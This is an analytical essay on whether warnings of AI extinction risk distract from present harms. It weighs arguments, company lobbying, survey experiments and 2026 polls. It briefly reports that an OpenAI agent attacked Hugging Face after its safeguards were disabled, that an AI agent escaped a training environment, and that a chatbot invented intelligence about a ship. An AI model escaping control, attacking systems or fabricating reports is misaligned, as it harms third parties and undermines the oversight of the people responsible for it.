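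The charge of distraction returned almost at once in Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept. Lennard argued that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. The timing also looked suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

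The science writer Philip Ball made a milder case on the same day in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but wanted urgent laws against fraud, child abuse images and deepfakes. He cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about extinction may obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends that. Ten days later, Branko Marcetic wrote in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people should investigate the danger of superintelligence but had become so fixated on it that they were forgetting the harm AI does now.

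### The argument in two premises

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype about AI and investment in it, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about AI that does not yet exist. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from that harm.

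The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues reject both premises and call the claim of distraction largely unsupported. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper partly evaluates criticism of his own employer's campaign. On the other side, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* article, is a vice president at Google. Both affiliations are reasons to check the evidence.

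The reconstruction sets too strict a test for the critics in one respect, because it requires all four effects when a critic needs to show only one that is large enough. If companies had used warnings of extinction to talk a government out of a law on facial recognition, that would be distraction even if investment had not changed.

### Hype and investment

Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. The dates support this argument, since Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter.

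The critics have a stronger case about earlier years, which Swoboda and colleagues don't discuss. People who feared or hoped for superintelligence helped to found and fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, although the early funding was small compared with what commercial investors have spent since.

Share prices are a rough test of whether fear of AI still attracts investors. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the executives called for a slowdown, the Nasdaq index fell by 147 points, or well under 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia fell by more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Investors seemed to separate companies that need continued spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

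This counts against the idea that a frightening statement reliably raises the value of AI companies. But it is weak evidence, because the executives had called for slower development as well as warning of a danger, and one day's prices can't show whether years of warnings have made AI look more powerful and therefore more valuable. The gains also suggest a motive that the critics of 2023 did not mention. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Hassabis had just endorsed a slower pace. If all the large companies slow down together, each can save money without falling behind.

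### Who speaks, and about what

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction gives executives their prominence. Academics, politicians and people from charities also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Money and access make executives prominent in policy debates about most industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down risks.

But a list of signatories doesn't show whom journalists and ministers listened to. In 2026 a junior researcher with no company to promote started the debate, but within a week much of it concerned what four rich men had posted online. In October, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of debate for years, and that reporters had hardly questioned Coxon's and Hubinger's claims because they assumed that people who make a technology know best. Ball also quoted Emily Bender's complaint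 about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse. But Coxon would have benefited from the same deference if he had resigned over fraud or surveillance. Former Facebook employees got wide coverage when they spoke about its effects on teenagers, which suggests that reporters value inside knowledge whatever the subject. The executives' position in September is also hard to describe as simple self-regulation, since the plan they endorsed included outside evaluators working inside the companies. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody yet knew whether the executives agreed on what that meant.

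The evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks is stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took an image generator offline in February 2024 and called its biased and historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable". They also cite a complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. Neither example is much help in judging whether companies steer discussion this way. Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, as any company must, and a company can restrict what its staff tell regulators while its leaders talk freely about the distant future.

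In May 2023 the OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they warned that applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar" would weaken the focus on such systems. They were asking for strict rules on a technology OpenAI did not yet sell and lighter rules on its existing products, which fell below that bar, though they may have been right that a chatbot does not need the same oversight as a superintelligence.

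Companies can also shape how people understand events after they happen. When an OpenAI agent attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, many reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explained that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that an outside agency's report on the incident described the agents as if they were staff, with "workstreams" and "coordinators", but never described the companies as having norms and ethics of their own.

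This is a good criticism of the framing, which leads readers to blame the software instead of the people who failed to secure it. But it is a poor reason to stop worrying about loss of control. Mitchell says that OpenAI's staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention, and people who fear more capable systems worry that somebody will not be.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the warnings have made politicians neglect current problems, and point to Californian laws on deepfakes.

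### Finite attention

Even if all four effects were real, they would amount to distraction only if present harms got less attention as a result. Richards and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study everything, and funders must choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to concentrate on the same issue. Calling the prevention of extinction a global priority therefore means asking for resources that would otherwise go to addressing surveillance, biased decisions or the effects of AI on workers.

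They also give examples of direct conflict. A rule against releasing models openly might help prevent an AI from escaping human control, but it could also protect monopolies and make models harder to inspect. A researcher who must fill in a form about existential risk may have less time to ask whether the model reinforces social biases. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may greatly reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

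The idea that attention is finite is sensible, and close to Nordmann's complaint about nanotechnology, but it doesn't show how much present harms lose. A regulator might have ten inspectors, all working on present harms, and move four of them to loss of control after an extinction warning. If a quarter of their new work also helps with present harms, perhaps because it makes companies record accidents, present harms get the equivalent of seven inspectors. If the warning also persuades the government to hire more staff, and the regulator divides them in the same way, it needs just over fourteen inspectors in total to give present harms the equivalent of ten again. If three-quarters of the new work helps with present harms, it needs just over eleven.

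The result therefore depends on how much the budget grows and how much the work overlaps. Richards and colleagues say little about growth, though they grant that talk of rogue superintelligence draws politicians' attention to AI safety. On overlap, they claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms but that "the converse is not true". This is wrong as a claim about working hours, because an inspector who moves back to discrimination cases stops working on loss of control.

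Richards and colleagues seem to mean that work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction. A superintelligence could harm people only through means such as weapons, automated factories or persuasion, so teaching people to resist AI scams would also protect them from a manipulative superintelligence. This is plausible, but work on extinction risk also helps with present harms. Richards and colleagues say that research on giving AI a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation would be useful now, and they don't want it to stop.

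Marcetic describes a case in which the two kinds of danger are hard to separate. In spring 2026, according to CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials discovered the error. An ordinary fault in a present-day system could have led to a war between nuclear powers. A rule requiring people to check AI-generated intelligence would suit both camps.

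The philosopher Huw Price makes a related point in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), citing Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Decisions about technology can be hard to reverse, so how governments handle today's systems may limit what they can do about later ones. If companies get used to publishing their accidents and paying for the damage, governments will have records and courts to rely on when systems are more dangerous. Dislike between the two camps may prevent such cooperation. Richards and colleagues regretted the split, noting that leaders in AI ethics had signed neither of the 2023 letters.

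### Whether companies profit from warnings

Warnings about extinction might benefit AI companies. They may work as advertising, because a machine that could destroy civilisation sounds impressive. They may also draw attention away from data centres and underpaid workers. They may lead to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, or help companies avoid stricter rules that someone else would write.

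The timing of the September 2026 warnings encouraged suspicion. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observed that AI companies were about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt. They would have been unusual marketing, since he accused both of his employers of gambling with people's lives and told the public not to trust them to act responsibly.

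The executives' statements are harder to judge, because some required a sacrifice and others did not. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, adding that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent had escaped from a training environment. The pause partly met Sacks's challenge, but the escape may have left the company little choice.

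On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, that AI companies should agree on capability limits and cross them only with enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

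They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until someone settles these points, the proposal does not require OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI could still be sincere. It argues that it needs shared rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and a company in that position would want its rivals to agree before it committed itself. But a company that wanted credit for caution without changing what it does could make the same proposal.

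Lobbying is better evidence of what companies want, because it concerns laws that would bind them. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to write plans for preventing catastrophes if their models cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold exempted nearly all smaller developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

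The companies have also funded opposing sides in the debate over AI regulation. In 2025, Brockman and Marc Andreessen's investment firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports such laws.

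In several cases companies warned about the danger and fought the safety laws, so the record does not show that they invented the danger to get such laws passed. The record fits Lennard's suspicion somewhat better, because a company can sound responsible in public while resisting anything a court could enforce. Anthropic fits that description less well than OpenAI. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and mentioned their influence over millions of users. A chief executive trying to distract people from corporate power would be unlikely to bring it up, though Amodei might still hope that people would regard his company as the exception.

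Clegg's remarks complicate the charge further. Meta released many of its models for anyone to download and modify, and strict rules on catastrophic risk would threaten that practice. It therefore had a commercial reason to say that people should concentrate on today's problems. Yet Meta was responsible for many of those problems and did not generally welcome laws about them either. In 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers copyright and transparency as well as severe risks.

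A financial motive is not enough to discredit the warnings, and Clegg's is not enough to discredit the distraction argument. Companies' interests are a reason to check what they say, and to give more weight to statements that go against those interests, such as support for a law with penalties.

### Small probabilities and high stakes

Price's paper is mainly a reply to *Nature*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones, because each sets its burden of proof by which mistake is worse. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing a real extinction risk would be the worst possible mistake, and that the burden therefore falls on the people who want to dismiss it.

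His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Managers at NASA were appalled by the advice, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

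For AI, Price suggests a much lower limit, based on airliners, which have roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights. He treats this rate as a crude maximum for a technology that threatens the species. It isn't clear what in AI corresponds to a flight, though. A risk of one in ten million for each new model is very different from the same risk for the whole century.

The principle is sound, and it works well against *Nature*'s dismissal of the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". As Price says, the editors had no body of expertise to justify such certainty. But the principle shows only that a risk deserves to be taken seriously. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. That is worth some effort to prevent, but road accidents kill about 1.2 million people every year. *Nature*'s editors could accept Price's low bar and still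 think that extinction gets too large a share of attention.

Richards and colleagues illustrate the difference with asteroids, saying that an impact could wipe people out but is so unlikely that governments rightly spend little on it. Governments have still taken this very small risk seriously, without making it a global priority. Astronomers have found almost all the large asteroids that come near Earth, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit.

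Price considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could demand anything by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Like Bostrom's defenders, he replies that experts' estimates of the danger are far from tiny, but the critics deny that those estimates are reasonable. Ball thinks Hubinger's figure of 10% was "plucked out of thin air". Price answers that engineers often have to rely on rough expert judgement, as they did with *Challenger*. But those engineers had designed the boosters and seen seals damaged on earlier flights, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

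The principle also applies to the warnings. *Nature*'s editors feared that talk of an all-powerful machine would encourage countries to race to build it and lead to new AI weapons, among other results. If there is even a small chance that the warnings could help start a nuclear war, then by Price's own rule the people who issue them should take it seriously. Amodei's essay shows how this could happen. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, which gives them a reason to keep that lead as large as possible.

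### How much depends on the size of the risk

A good deal of the dispute comes down to how likely extinction is. If the chance over the next decade were above about one in 700, the expected deaths would exceed those from road accidents in the same period, even without counting future generations. Hubinger's estimate is at least seventy times higher than that. Someone who shares it can hardly regard the warnings as a distraction, and someone who puts the chance at one in a billion can hardly regard them as anything else. (Spending also depends on what works, and seat belts have a much better record than research on controlling superintelligence.)

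Richards and colleagues say almost as much themselves. They call extinction by a rogue AI possible but very unlikely, because AI relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs and would have reason to keep them alive. Before it could do without them, someone would have to automate mines, shipping and factories, and people could intervene at each stage. They are willing to reconsider the priority of the danger if it comes closer. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might find ways to get resources or manipulate the people who could intervene. A sufficiently capable machine could do so by definition, so the disagreement becomes about whether anybody will build one, and how soon.

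Richards and colleagues also argued that AI researchers can't really believe in the danger, because otherwise they would want to stop their research or put it under strict government control. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weak now that Senator Bernie Sanders has promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and the heads of the leading companies say they want to slow down.

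The two sides still disagree about the probability of extinction after the events of 2026. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he referred to the attack on Hugging Face, and Ball was amazed that he had no better answer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account of what people inside the companies think, but told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. The summary at the top of Ball's September article says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Todd's review shows that this is mistaken for recent forecasts of what AI can do. But a good forecast of test scores is not evidence for a 10% chance of extinction, and Coxon's critics are right to ask for the steps that connect the two.

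People who agreed about the probability could still disagree about other parts of the dispute, including whether the warnings displaced anything. Even if everyone accepted Hubinger's figure, the Kenyan workers who labelled violent text would still deserve better pay, and OpenAI would still be responsible for leaving its model a route to the internet.

No estimate can answer the political question of why private companies should make such decisions at all. Lennard raises it by pointing to the billionaires who would profit from both AI and AI safety, and Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* does so without calling extinction a distraction. The article argues that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it wipes people out. It also argues that ruthless companies should not have the power to shape humanity's future, and on that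 view the warnings are a reason to take power away from the people who issue them.

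## Experiments on what the public worries about

If attention is as limited as the critics of 2023 and 2026 assumed, people who read about extinction should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their experiments are the most direct evidence so far on the distraction argument, and no other team seems to have published a replication or a contrary result.

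### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies in 2024. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, and nobody took part in more than one study.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about the immediate harm AI does to society, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic, not in how sensational they were.

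Participants then rated statements about what AI might do, using up to three measures. "Capability" is how likely it is that AI will cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" is how likely the outcome is within the next ten years. "Impact" is how significant the outcome would be if it happened. Someone who thinks AI could design a deadly plague, but that people will prevent this, might rate capability and impact high but likelihood low.

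Study 1 used only the capability measure. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2. Study 3 used all three measures.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not invent predictions to fit the results. Researchers usually count an effect as significant if its *p*-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large if the headlines did nothing, is below 0.05. If none of the 69 effects existed, three or four would pass that test by luck on average. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also report adjusted *p*-values, which set a stricter standard to allow for the number of tests.

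The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
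| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines changed people's views of existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Without that change, the experiments could not have tested whether thinking about existential risk distracts people from present harms.

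Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are increases, though only the one from Study 1 is clearly significant after adjustment. In that study, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. This is plausible, since a frightening story about AI may make it seem more dangerous in general.

A critic could still argue that existential risks displaced immediate ones somewhat in relative terms. In Study 1, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks rose by 0.28 and those for immediate risks rose by 0.18, narrowing the gap by a tenth of a point. But immediate risks started with much higher ratings. In Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones and thought immediate risks were more likely to occur.

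### The fall in Study 2

In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This is the only decrease in the table and the largest change on the ten-point scale. Its adjusted *p*-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is practically as strong as it would be at 0.049.

The adjustment guards against false alarms, which is useful when researchers claim to have found an effect. Here the conclusion is that there is *no* effect, and a stricter standard makes that conclusion easier to reach. Without the adjustment, the *p*-value is below 0.005, so Study 2 on its own would be fair evidence of a modest distraction.

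Study 3 is the main reason to doubt the fall of 0.42. It had more participants and found a rise of 0.11. The *p*-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points, so the true effect in that study probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside this range.

If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap this wide between their results would occur only about once in a hundred times. Differences between the studies might explain it. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, whereas in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. The gap could also be due to chance, because anyone who searches a long list of results for the strangest pair will find something unusual.

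Participants in Study 3 rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and of AI's benefits, which is somewhat odd, since human extinction would be far worse than biased software. They probably gave high ratings to anything that sounded important, or rated extinction lower because they didn't believe in it. Either tendency makes a change of 0.42 in the impact ratings hard to interpret.

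### "No consistent evidence" and "do not distract"

The paper's title states that existential risk narratives do not distract from immediate harms, but the results section makes the weaker claim that the researchers "do not find consistent evidence" that such narratives systematically do so. An experiment can fail to find an effect because there is none, because the effect is too small to detect with the number of participants, or because it varies from one situation to another.

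To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers first have to decide how small is too small, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Hoes and Gilardi name no such limit, but the figures from Study 3 allow a rough check. They make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale unlikely, for both the impact and the likelihood of immediate risks. Study 3 is therefore good evidence against distraction of this kind for someone who would worry only about a fall of half a point, but not for someone who thinks 0.1 points matters when it is spread over millions of voters.

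Others have repeated the bolder version. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". It quotes Hoes's announcement that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The post objects to that phrase, but reasonably observes that a researcher who uses it was unlikely to be biased in favour of the extinction warnings.

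Two worries are substitutes if more of one means less of the other, and complements if they grow together. Study 1 is some evidence that worries about AI are complements, while the fall in Study 2 is some evidence that they are substitutes. Study 3 slightly favors complements but doesn't settle the question.

### From headlines to budgets

Critics of the warnings mostly worry about the effect of years of coverage, but participants in these experiments read five headlines once. By February 2024, many people in the control group had probably already heard that AI might cause extinction, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines on people familiar with the message. If the warnings of 2023 had made everyone less concerned about present harms, all four groups would have started from that lower level of concern, and comparing them would not have revealed the drop.

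Ratings also don't force participants to make trade-offs. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software ten out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both. The earlier studies did include rankings, which force some choice, and a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to behaviour, but the published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. A sharper test might be to give each participant $100 to divide between charities, or to ask legislators which of two bills should get a hearing.

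Another limitation is the comparison with people who read nothing. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page usually leaves some other story off it. If that story is about wrongful arrests, readers don't develop the concern it would have raised, even if the extinction story doesn't reduce the concern they already have. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare people who read extinction headlines with people who read headlines about present harms.

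The experiments provide the least evidence about the people who make the decisions. Most of the effects in Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument involve investors, executives or politicians, and none of them depends on what an ordinary reader thinks of a headline. A minister could neglect facial recognition because of a summit on superintelligence even if the public stayed just as worried about facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise argues that the study's results count against a simple form of distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

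### Messages that move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them involved, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

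The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the participant had to pick the most and least compelling. Each participant therefore saw each message a little more than three times on average. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, with very similar scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

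Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract is therefore wrong to say that it came last "across all demographics". Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could drag down its average. One message, about a person whose AI therapist made them doubt reality, did this to mental health, which scored zero without it. Better wording might have helped existential risk too, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

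Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that many participants thought extinction unlikely.

The test also measures what people say would move them, which may differ from what actually moves them. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

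The experiment did not test whether reading about extinction changed how people responded to messages about jobs, so it did not measure distraction. It does make one kind of distraction less plausible. If extinction is the theme least likely to get people to sign a petition, it is a poor way to draw public pressure away from jobs and children. But the fieldwork took place in October 2025, almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news, and people may respond differently now.

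Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, want protection from catastrophe as well as from everyday harms. They propose using public concern about present harms to win safeguards that would also serve people who fear extinction. For example, anger about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that the plan could fail if politicians settle for something shallow, such as an age limit on chatbots.

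### An evening at Harvard

Extinction arguments can persuade people who listen to them for an hour. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a talk of about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

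The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, though the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 people in the analysis, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and six gave a lower one.

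Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. This pattern would make sense if the arguments were new to the newcomers and familiar to the experts, but two experts are far too few to show that expertise makes people more sceptical.

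About 180 people attended, so the analysis covers only half of them, and the audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a July 2023 poll, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The study had no control group, Soares helped to write it, and attendees may have felt pressure to agree with him after the talk. Kestin and Soares list the audience's self-selection and the social pressure among the study's limitations.

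The survey contained no question about present harms. Adding one to each form, on a topic such as fraud or biased software, would have given a rough idea of whether an hour on extinction reduces concern about anything else. The event does show why the Zurich results may not apply to longer exposure. Five headlines are little exposure, and someone who leaves a lecture convinced that everyone may die could well change their priorities more than a newspaper reader would.

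### The polls of autumn 2026

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, several polls asked Americans about extinction, everyday harms or both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

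The 73% figure needs some care, because the question was whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, goes a little too far in concluding that most Americans believe such a risk exists, although many probably do.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September, asked about both kinds of worry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as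 many said the same about protecting workers. If eight in ten gave each answer, at least six in ten must have given both, so most Americans worry about losing control of AI as well as about jobs.

Respondents to the poll could call everything important, as they could in the Zurich ratings. Quinnipiac, by contrast, made respondents choose, and 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The first category includes a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen, and such an attack could kill more people than any rogue agent has. The answers are therefore better evidence of whom people blame than of whether they are thinking about the present or the future.

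Roser compared five surveys that ask for an overall view of AI in different ways. All of them found more negative views than positive ones, though the balance depends on the wording. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer in June 2026, 37% chose it, while 52% said they were more concerned than excited and 9% said they were more excited. In 2021, only about twice as many people were concerned as excited.

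Roser left out polls of people who sign up to take surveys, because such samples can be badly biased. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who came from Prolific, had also signed up to take surveys. Their comparison between groups doesn't require a representative sample, because each group contains the same sort of people. But their other main finding, that people worry more about immediate risks than existential ones, describes Prolific users in 2024 and may not hold for the whole public.

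### Whether the worries rise together

Worry about AI causing human extinction has grown since 2023, mainly among liberals. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, by the polling company YouGov, reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives concerned about it hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

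Concern about more ordinary harms also grew. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on an October Pew survey of 5,273 adults. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on school education over the next 20 years had risen sharply, and young adults were driving the increase. Some of this concern predates the September warnings. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) described growing concern among young people, particularly about jobs.

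Political differences also suggest that fear of extinction and worry about jobs do not compete for a limited supply of concern. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its effect on jobs, according to a Pew report that Roser cites. Most liberals are Democrats, so fear of extinction has grown in broadly the same part of the public that worries more about jobs.

That doesn't mean fear of extinction caused the other worries to grow. People who distrust technology companies, or who dislike a president who opposes slowing AI down, may become more worried about everything AI does. A common cause like this would make both kinds of worry rise even if each slightly weakened the other. The polls also can't show how much people would have worried about jobs or schools if Coxon had resigned quietly.

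Quinnipiac's two 2026 polls offer limited evidence because they came before and after the September warnings. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, when extinction was widely covered in the news, 53% did. The difference could be sampling error, so the polls show no sign of a large fall in concern about everyday harm, but they don't rule out a small one.

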